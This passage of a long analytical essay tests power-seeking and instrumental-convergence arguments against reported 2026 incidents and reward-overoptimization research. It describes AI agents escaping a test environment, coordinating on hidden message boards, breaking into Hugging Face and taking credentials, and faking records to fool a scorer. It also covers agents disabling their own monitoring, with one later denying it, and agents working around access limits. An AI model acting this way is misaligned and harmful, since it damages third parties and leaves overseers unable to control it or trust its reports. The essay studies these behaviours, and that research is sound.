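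That is weak evidence about agents, because the model was describing what it would do and nothing depended on its answer. VeriHarm-Bench showed that coding agents often destroy files that they very probably know people want to keep. Thorstad's stronger point is that none of the known failures comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five problems with the theorems. They often prove something other than what the argument needs, such as that agents keep their options open. They assume an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but model it with methods too simple to capture human thinking. They assume almost nothing about the agent's designers, so they can't show what designers are likely to build. Some of the threats they describe have easy technical fixes. And many of the theorems are about agents that lack moral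 understanding or motivation, although current models can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements.

One of the models Thorstad examines, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), does deal with resources. It divides the universe into regions and gives an agent preferences about each. The agent is willing to drain a region it doesn't care about, and prefers to do so if the resources bring more value elsewhere. Thorstad objects that such a result depends on how the agent weighs one thing against another rather than on instrumental convergence. The result is close to Russell's argument that an optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out.

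Most of this criticism targets the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An agent can take someone else's processors or cancel a stranger's gym booking without wanting power over anyone. The claim that agents will pursue resources to some extent is enough to predict harms of that size, and Thorstad's strongest objection doesn't apply to them. The objection about designers still applies, because people choose rewards for coding agents with some care.

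Turner also came to doubt what the theorems had shown. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened an early statement of the results because one of them was "a bit tautological". Both sides of an equation linking power to instrumental convergence depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a good chance of finding a general theorem, and in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* he called his formalisms "great abstractions" for understanding the subject. He later called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. If he is right, we can learn little about how many trained agents will seek power by counting the reward functions that favour it. Krakovna and Kramar count learned goals instead, but they had to assume that training picks one at random.

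### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow found more support for keeping one's goals than for anything else on Bostrom's list. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it currently has. Suppose that on Monday a robot wants to win chess games and plays as well as it can. On Tuesday it drops that goal and stops playing. The robot never fails to pursue the goal while it has it, so stopping doesn't violate the requirement.

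The obvious objection is that the robot may have to decide on Monday whether to let the change happen, and by Monday's standards the change is bad. In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong, a commenter put this in terms of what the agent maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_{t_0}$ is the agent's *present* measure of value. The agent judges the whole future by what it values now, so it has reason to prevent changes to its values. An agent that instead used $V_t$, its measure of value at time $t$, would not have that reason. The commenter thought we would probably build the first kind because humans are roughly like that, current AIs seem a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

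In a reply to readers, Southan considered another reason an agent might resist change. If it believes some act is wrong, it might refuse to become an agent that will do it. But this reason requires moral beliefs, and the convergence thesis is supposed to hold even for agents that have none.

Gallow's agent uses her current desires to evaluate any change to them, so she tends to keep them. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires her to reason that way. If they are right, whether an AI protects its goals depends on how its developers built and trained it, and predicting that it will do so requires evidence about that process. The commenter implicitly accepts this, because the reply is a forecast about what developers will build.

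### A vague thesis and a poor record

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, published on 23 October 2026 by a LessWrong user who writes as Arepo, makes the most sweeping criticism. Arepo (2026) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is so vague that it may never have predicted anything, and suspects that no one can repair the definition. Arepo also classes it with other broad predictions that people made before they had data, which have rarely come true. Arepo says at the start of the post that they are not an expert and have spent perhaps two or three hundred hours learning about current technical work on AI safety.

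More careful critics support its complaint about vagueness. Gallow and Thorstad both had to separate claims that the standard definition combines, and Thorstad lists three later papers whose definitions mention only what is *useful* to an agent. Even usefulness needs explaining. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and finds that two leading accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, don't supply what it needs. But calling the thesis beyond repair is an exaggeration, because Gallow's version is precise, although mostly false.

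The argument from track records is weaker. It depends on which predictions are grouped together, and even a group with a poor record contains some true ones. Omohundro derived the AI drives he predicted from expected-utility theory, so one could also group them with predictions in economics.

Arepo objects as well to how people have used the thesis to explain particular events, including the Hugging Face attack. Arbital offers a partial defence of this practice. If we found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could tell that someone had designed it without knowing its purpose, because many purposes would call for such cables and chance wouldn't produce them. In the same way, we might recognise an AI's behaviour as a means to some goal that we can't identify. How much we learn depends on how likely the behaviour is without such a goal:

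$$\frac{P(\text{means}\mid\text{act})}{P(\text{no means}\mid\text{act})} = \frac{P(\text{act}\mid\text{means})}{P(\text{act}\mid\text{no means})}\times\frac{P(\text{means})}{P(\text{no means})}$$

Suppose agents that need money mine cryptocurrency in 2% of tasks, while agents with a leftover habit or an infected package do so in 1%. Seeing an agent mine would then only double the odds that it needed money. Nobody knows the real figures for ROME, so we cannot tell how strongly the incident supports Omohundro's theory.

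The Hugging Face attack is a better match in one respect. In a passage that Clark quotes, Omohundro warned that a chess robot "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", and OpenAI's agent did break into other machines. But it did so to get the answers to a test, which help with one goal, whereas the convergence thesis concerns things that help with most goals. We can predict that an agent might steal answers just from knowing that it is pursuing a high score and that the answers are within reach.

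### What a fair test requires

Critics of AI safety as a whole have made a similar complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, first published on the website of their company, Mechanize, that there is no standard argument for them to answer and no text that the whole field accepts. They are defending their own work against people who think it will destroy the world, so they are not neutral. A commenter objected that it is unfair to count only empirical evidence. The objection is reasonable when deciding whether to take precautions, since a good argument can justify those without data, but less so when deciding whether an incident confirmed a prediction, because then we need to know what would have disconfirmed it.

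The claim that AI will cause human extinction can't be tested directly. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) therefore ask what a theoretical model would need to be informative about the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to extinction. The model can't simply include an action labelled "harm", because the difficulty of defining what people value is part of the argument. It must include an outcome that represents extinction and an agent that can take apart almost anything in its surroundings. The agent must also have a way round any restrictions, for example by using other agents, copying itself or exploiting something its designers didn't know about. Finally, experts would have to be able to work out the best strategy in the model and prove that it is the best. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all these features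 would be too complicated to solve, so the danger could be real even if science couldn't detect it.

Claims about taking processors or resisting shutdown are much easier to test. A fair test would name the behaviour in advance, the conditions under which it should occur, and a result that would count against the theory. For example, an experimenter could give a coding agent the chance to take idle processors that belong to another team, in one version of a task where extra computing power helps and in another where it doesn't. The quantity of interest is

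$$\Delta = P(\text{take}\mid\text{helps}) - P(\text{take}\mid\text{does not help})$$

$\Delta$ should be clearly above zero if the agent takes processors in order to finish the task, and close to zero if it takes them out of leftover habit. The experimenter would also have to check separately that the agent can tell when extra processors help. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain away any failure by saying that the agent wasn't capable enough.

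Clark is unusual in stating what would disprove the argument, but only one of the four criteria is testable with today's methods.

### Omohundro's list

Omohundro's drives vary a great deal in how easily they could fail such a test.

| Drive | A result that would count against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting itself | The agent resists shutdown no more often before finishing its task than after | It may expect another task |
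| Acquiring resources | It takes processors as often when they are useless as when they help | "Resources" can mean almost anything |
| Improving itself | It declines a free upgrade that would help with many later tasks | A short task gives no reason to upgrade |
| Being rational | It keeps paying to travel from Memphis to New York to Chicago and back | The claim covers only advanced systems |
| Preserving its utility function | It accepts a new goal that is worse by its present one, with nothing in return | We must know its present goal |
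| Preventing counterfeit utility | It prefers a false sign of success to the real thing | We must know which of the two it values |
| Using resources efficiently | It wastes processors that its own task needs | Most successful systems will pass |

The predictions that a system will protect itself and acquire resources are specific enough to be proved wrong once the experimenter has fixed the task and defined what counts as a resource. The prediction that it will improve itself is also specific enough if the system has a long enough series of tasks ahead of it. The travel test for rationality gives the clearest result, but a defender can always say that a system that fails it isn't advanced enough yet. To rule out that reply, someone would have to specify beforehand how advanced a system must be, using a measure other than the consistency of its choices.

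The drives concerning the utility function are harder to test, because we can't tell whether an agent is protecting its goal without knowing what the goal is. Omohundro expected an AI to avoid counterfeit utility, meaning signs of success without actual success. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle looks like a counterexample, but a defender of the theory can say that the agent only ever valued the score, so the utility it gained was real. Unless we can identify an agent's goal independently, the theory is compatible both with agents that avoid counterfeit utility and with agents that appear to pursue it.

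Efficiency has the opposite problem. Training favours systems that don't waste what they need, so finding that they use resources well would be unsurprising and would add little support for Omohundro's theory. Finding that they waste resources they need would be more informative. If ROME's mining took up processors that its coding tasks needed and brought nothing in return, the incident counts against the efficiency drive, though people usually cite it as evidence for Omohundro's theory.

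Omohundro also qualifies every item on the list by saying that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Developers now train their models not to resist shutdown or take things without permission, so a defender of the theory can attribute a model's good behaviour to that training. A fair test would therefore have to use a version of the model from before that training, as Højmark and colleagues did when they looked for reward-seeking in o3, or specify in advance how much of the unwanted behaviour should remain afterwards.

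## What the incidents of 2026 show

Nobody has yet run the experiment with the idle processors, but an incident in July 2026 left much better evidence about causes and motives than ROME's mining did. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and tens of thousands of messages they had sent each other. It studied this material and let three outside researchers examine it too, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

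### From an impossible task to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

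Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the hidden data. On 8 July an agent with such a task noticed that many others were using the same internal service to install software, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

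The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and they could have received full marks by submitting it. But their instructions said they would fail if they didn't use the intended flaw. They also concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check this by reading the record of their work. They therefore spent days on large joint projects to get past this check, although OpenAI hadn't set one up, as far as the investigators could tell.

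The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought its private datasets might include records of earlier runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent found a way to get data out of the company's systems and told the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board around that time, over 90% quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total. They reached Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some private data, and used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

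Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then the attack had produced little that would help deceive the scorer. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked its own agents to it.

The short version of the story, that an OpenAI agent broke in to steal test answers, is therefore wrong about the number of agents and only partly right about the motive.

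### How far to trust the two accounts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is sold to the public. The investigators worked from about 1,300 records that OpenAI supplied. To check how complete these were, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

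Most of the records were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and noticed that the agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied to them.

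The investigation's independence is also open to question. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

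The most important limit is that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training. Everything publicly known about that comes from OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not check or see before it was published. OpenAI has good access to the facts, but it also has an interest in finding causes that it can fix.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched the written reasoning from the main model's training runs for similar behaviour and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software and was allowed to compare outputs but not to see the original. It found a way to read the original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made that sort of behaviour more likely.

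Agents had also increasingly explored off-limits parts of their environment, mostly when a tool they needed was missing or broken. In one case, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time on the machine. It received a reward for this too. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says there are too many to catch them all.

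Here the forbidden step made the attempt succeed, unlike a useless step that training may reinforce because it happened to be part of a successful attempt. The training score depended on the result and left out how the agent got it, which is the kind of omission that Wiener and Russell warned about.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool when that tool is switched on. In rare cases, agents in training began leaving notes for each other when it was off. OpenAI believes they had generalised from the official tool, and says training then reinforced the new habit. During the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The diary entries from the game with the 0.02-point messages began in much the same way, as a rewarded habit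 that appeared where nobody had asked for it, but unlike the notes, they did not go on to earn rewards of their own.

There had been an earlier message board. In May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database file it needed left a note asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The main model went through part of its training while this board existed. OpenAI erased the messages in early July, after a warning in late June and a related outage, but the model had already learned from that period.

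Someone who knew only that the model's objective was to pass ExploitGym tasks could not have known any of this. If the tasks in May had worked, the same objective might have produced a model less likely to seek out others. This is a guess, since nobody has trained that model, but OpenAI's account makes it reasonable.

### Tasks that never end

The clearest numbers in OpenAI's report concern which tasks led to trouble. Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up only 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. To compare a typical unsolved task with a typical solved one, we divide each group's share of the discussion by the number of tasks in the group:

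$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx \frac{0.00470}{0.00010} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a task that some model had solved. For example, if all 198 unsolved tasks appeared there, only about 15 of the 700 solved tasks did.

An agent can stop working on an ordinary coding task once the tests pass, but an impossible task has no such stopping point. The agent can always try something else, and after the permitted methods have failed, only methods that aren't permitted are left. Pan had already found something similar on a small scale in experiments with error messages.

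The figure of 47 also comes close to the comparison needed for a fair test of instrumental reasoning. Looking for another way to pass is much more useful to an agent with an impossible task than to one that can simply solve its task. If agents do it as a means to an end, it should be much more common when the task is impossible, and it was.

But agents with impossible tasks also kept working longer, which gave them more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that the chance of taking part could rise with *reasoning effort*, roughly the amount of thinking a model may do before it has to finish. Some agents were allowed far more of it than customers can buy. The report doesn't break down participation by task and effort together, so we can't tell how much of the factor of 47 comes from the impossibility and how much from the extra time. The 198 tasks also don't exactly match the impossible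 ones. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, but agents may have solved some of those another way.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and *harness* (the software that gives a model tools and passes on its commands) that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the plainer instructions it uses for research. "Could fall" suggests a good case rather than an average one, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness. Even so, if the effect is anywhere near this size, the tasks alone don't determine how often agents break out.

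Those who think the side effects are predictable can answer that the product instructions are part of the objective, because they tell the model to stay within bounds. They can add that Omohundro's prediction allowed for countermeasures. Both replies are fair, and they imply that a forecaster needs to read the instructions as well as the task.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive they found. Each of the 100 could have several motives.

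| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to inspect these tags in detail and warn that some may be wrong. The tags also cover only what the agents wrote, and only one hour of a battle plan that changed from day to day. The same AI assigned each agent a main motive, which was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of agents and to get solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might read another agent's record for its answer or for clues about how the scorer had treated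 it.

OpenAI's report describes agents that looked for solutions online in order to cheat, and hardly mentions their interest in the scorer. The outside account is probably more accurate, because many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they had a way to produce the answers anyway.

OpenAI also calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which blurs the distinction between means and side effects, as the Alibaba team's phrase "instrumental side effects" does. On this evidence, the break-in was a means, because the agents chose it to try to pass the evaluations. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, because that harm played no part in the choice.

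The conduct of one leading agent, which coordinated much of the work on the board, supports this reading. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ones that ran the test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection. If it had been acting out of habit alone, it probably would have continued.

The investigators found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something worth sharing. The 66 agents with an interest in infrastructure or credentials are especially relevant to Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments, because access to other people's computers is useful for many purposes. However, most of these agents also wanted to know about the scorer, so we can't tell from the tally how many would have wanted the access for its own sake or for some later use.

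Helping other agents is the hardest motive to explain by the objective, because the test scored each agent separately. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of them thought their chances were already gone, because they had seen the answer in a way they expected the scorer to penalise. One still had a very large allowance left and hesitated. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with little to lose gives up little by helping, but that doesn't explain why it cared about the others' results. Training for teamwork might explain that. However, the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before it finished, because the risk to its score seemed too great.

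### Five things an investigator got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers, later listed five things she had got wrong before the investigation began. She had read OpenAI's first announcement and some press coverage, so she already knew that models had broken into Hugging Face.

She underestimated the scale. She found 1,200 separate agents, 700 of which attacked together, when she had imagined a few agents that got out separately, or one agent with several helpers. She was also wrong about how the agents communicated. They had several message boards, and the main one was not the first of that week. When she had read that agents left each other "notes", she thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries that agents write for themselves during long tasks.

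Like many people, she thought the agents were looking for the answers, when most of them were trying to find out about the scorer. She had not expected them to risk their own tasks for each other, and she had not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour. The investigators found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, and in the reasoning they read, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

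One person's surprise is limited evidence, because someone else might have guessed better, but it suggests how much remains uncertain even after a prediction of the general kind of side effect has come true. A forecaster who reasoned only from the objective had some chance of predicting the last point, since an agent that expects its methods to be checked can raise its expected score by deceiving the checker. But that forecaster would have had little reason to expect the scale, the message boards or the sacrifices, which all depended on how the agents interacted.

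### How the three views did

The incidents support the view that harm is predictable from the objective, at least for the type of behaviour. As that view implies, agents under strong pressure to pass a test looked for ways around it and gathered access and credentials that seemed useful, and losses to a company outside the test did little to stop them. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, so ignorance of the rule didn't cause the harm.

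The incident is weaker support for instrumental convergence itself, because the 700 attackers all had the same kind of goal. The training runs are better evidence, because their tasks had little in common. One agent was trying to get the documents linked from a spreadsheet, another a protein file, and a third a post with the right time on it, and each tried to reach something beyond its permitted environment. But OpenAI picked these examples in hindsight, and each agent faced an obstacle that wider access might remove, so the examples don't show how agents behave without such an obstacle.

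Two findings count against the view. First, an agent that maximised the score as OpenAI actually computed it would have submitted its answer by 9 July without involving Hugging Face. A forecaster who understood the scoring perfectly would therefore have predicted less harm than occurred. An accurate prediction also required knowing what the agents believed about the scorer. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that o3's behaviour came to depend on what it had read about its grader. Second, the volunteers are hard to reconcile with Omohundro's drive towards self-protection. They fit Bostrom's version better, since he allowed that software which exists in many copies may lose little when one of them ends.

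The emergent view better explained how the attack grew. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that the attack worked. A single accepted cheat had a comparable effect in Vaid's experiments, published four months later. The spillover from teamwork training, the earlier board and the effect of the harness are also consistent with this view. But the view was a poor source of forecasts, because it implied that training and interaction would matter but not in which direction. If the agents had instead reported each other to OpenAI, supporters of the view could have explained that by training and interaction as well. OpenAI's search through old training runs was not a forecast either, since it came after the event.

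Sceptics expected the theory to leave most of the important facts open, and it did. We couldn't have predicted from Omohundro's or Bostrom's work whether there would be one attacker or 700, or whether they would come from 1% of runs or half. Thorstad's narrower claim, that known failures come nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity, also still holds. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people, though they could have missed stronger ones. But Thorstad also cited current models' grasp of morality as a reason to doubt the power-seeking arguments. In this incident, ethical doubts occasionally led an agent to hold back but rarely made a practical difference. A security team that had listened only to the sceptics would have had no particular reason to guard against agents breaking into a third company's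 servers. The old warning about the chess robot, though vague, did at least point to that danger.

### The disclosures of October

Two sets of cases published in October 2026 help show whether the Hugging Face attack was a freak event. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

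According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Most were examples of what Anthropic calls *persistence*. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that unclear tasks come up every day in real use.

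OpenAI's cases, made public later that month, concern its own safety monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that they happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank them among its most severe incidents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents weakened the monitoring systems, and one later denied it. Zorz (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the reason is still unknown.

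Part of the pattern does repeat. In most of Anthropic's cases, as in July, an agent met an obstacle to its task and treated a restriction as another obstacle to get around. Anthropic trains its models separately from OpenAI, so the cause can't be a quirk of one company's training run, although both companies may reward persistence in similar ways. This is good evidence that agents will sometimes use forbidden means when they can't finish a task by permitted ones. That prediction in kind is narrower than Omohundro's and more useful to a security team. OpenAI's monitoring cases fit it only if the monitoring stood in the way of the coding tasks. Unless someone shows that it did, those cases are no better explained than ROME's mining.

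The more serious incidents that Anthropic had reported earlier had a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude entered real companies' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude was more or less doing the assigned task when it attacked the systems it found. As in the Hugging Face case, outsiders suffered partly because of a false belief about the test, although Claude's belief came from its instructions and the OpenAI agents had formed theirs by themselves. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

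Nothing Anthropic has published so far shows the escape or the teamwork happening again. None of its four October categories involves agents organising each other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal tests of unreleased models found no case of a model breaking out of the company's test environment to reach outside resources that were off limits. The search did find several configuration errors that the models had used.

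## How far the rate of such behaviour can be forecast

A security team that knows agents will sometimes use forbidden means can watch for them, but it needs to know how often this will happen to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Researchers have measured how some kinds of misbehaviour grow with optimisation, and which conditions make others more or less frequent. Only a few have made a forecast and then checked it.

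### When more optimisation starts to hurt

The earliest good forecast was of how far a developer can optimise an imperfect score before the results get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this for language models trained on human preferences. Developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict the choices, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Because collecting human choices is expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with one large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used their scores as the imperfect score.

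The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the chosen answers drift away from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. They found that the true reward follows

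$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ how fast further drift spoils them. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, it behaves like this:

| Drift, $d$ | True reward, $d(1 - 0.1d)$ | Answers to choose from, $n$ |
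|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| 3.16 | 2.16 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

With these constants, nobody would reach the peak by best-of-n, because each further step needs vastly more answers. In the experiments, the constants put the peak within reach, and the true reward did start to fall. RL moves the model much further from its starting point, because each training step builds on the last. The formula that best fit the RL results was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

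Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let them predict how high the true reward would get before it fell. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but their true reward peaked at almost the same drift as that of smaller ones.

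Simple random noise in the score would not produce this fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any apparent gain is real, so picking the highest score still helps. The fall therefore means either that strong optimisation favours answers whose scores are systematically wrong, or that the noise does not follow a bell curve.

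Not everything fitted. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the imperfect score itself, and more preference data helped without following a neat rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since supplied one. They prove, in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

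$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing left to learn from. Data help very slowly too. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the ceiling by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

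The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also describes training methods that use no separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fit the data about as well.

This work supports Wiener and Russell's argument that optimising an incomplete objective eventually does damage. It shows the same rise and fall as the courier's table, with constants measured in experiments on a particular reward model. Nobody can work out those constants from the objective. The law also covers only the average quality of answers, so it can't be used to forecast how often an agent will break into a server.

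### Agents that change abruptly

If the rate of harmful behaviour rises smoothly, a developer can see the trend and stop in time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with little warning in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing an Atari game) and trained agents of increasing size on each. In five of the nine, larger agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

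In the traffic task, a self-driving car had to merge onto a busy road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed across all cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, so it never finished its journey. Stopping can still produce a higher average speed. Suppose that 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second and that letting in one more slows all 20 to 27. The average is 27 if the car merges and 28.5 if it stays stopped. Anyone who watched only the small agents would have concluded that the reward worked well.

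Russell could have foreseen a failure like the stranded passenger, because the reward left out journey time. The model size at which it would happen was harder to foresee, and Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends is not enough. Their results also count against the idea that almost any flawed objective leads to trouble, since four of the nine flaws did no such harm. In the Atari game, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible mostly produced better scores.

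Researchers were already arguing about sudden jumps in what language models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This use of "emergent" is close to *unforeseen*, with the added claim that foresight was impossible. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, gives the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

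Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump comes from how performance is measured. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit sum right with probability $p$, and the marker gives credit only when all four are right. The score is then $p^4$, which rises from 6% to 41% to 81% as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. The underlying skill improved steadily, and a marker who gave credit for each digit would have predicted the rise.

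Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be misleading, since writing 2724 for 9724 counts as a small error even though the answer is off by 7,000. Some jumps, such as one in translation from French to English, also appear on smoother measures. In the most helpful later study they describe, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. A single series of models therefore seems to jump, while the *probability* that a model succeeds rises smoothly with size. If that holds generally, developers can forecast what share of models of a given size will learn such an ability, but not whether a particular model will.

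The argument about measures does little to explain away the traffic result, because journey time is a smooth measure and still got worse abruptly. An all-or-nothing measure is also often the right one for harm, since a break-in that gets three-quarters of the way does the victim much less damage than one that succeeds. Forecasters should therefore track the underlying gradual quantity and work out when it will reach the level at which serious harm occurs.

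A drop in cheating during training can also mislead developers, because it may be temporary. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed two models as they learned to solve programming problems in an environment where they could cheat. For about ten training steps they tried to cheat and failed. From step 10 to about step 25 they mostly attempted honest solutions, and then they went back to cheating and succeeded. A developer who checked at step 20 would have thought the problem had gone away. But the same three phases appeared in all five repetitions with each model, so a developer who has seen the pattern once has good reason to keep checking.

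### Changing one condition at a time

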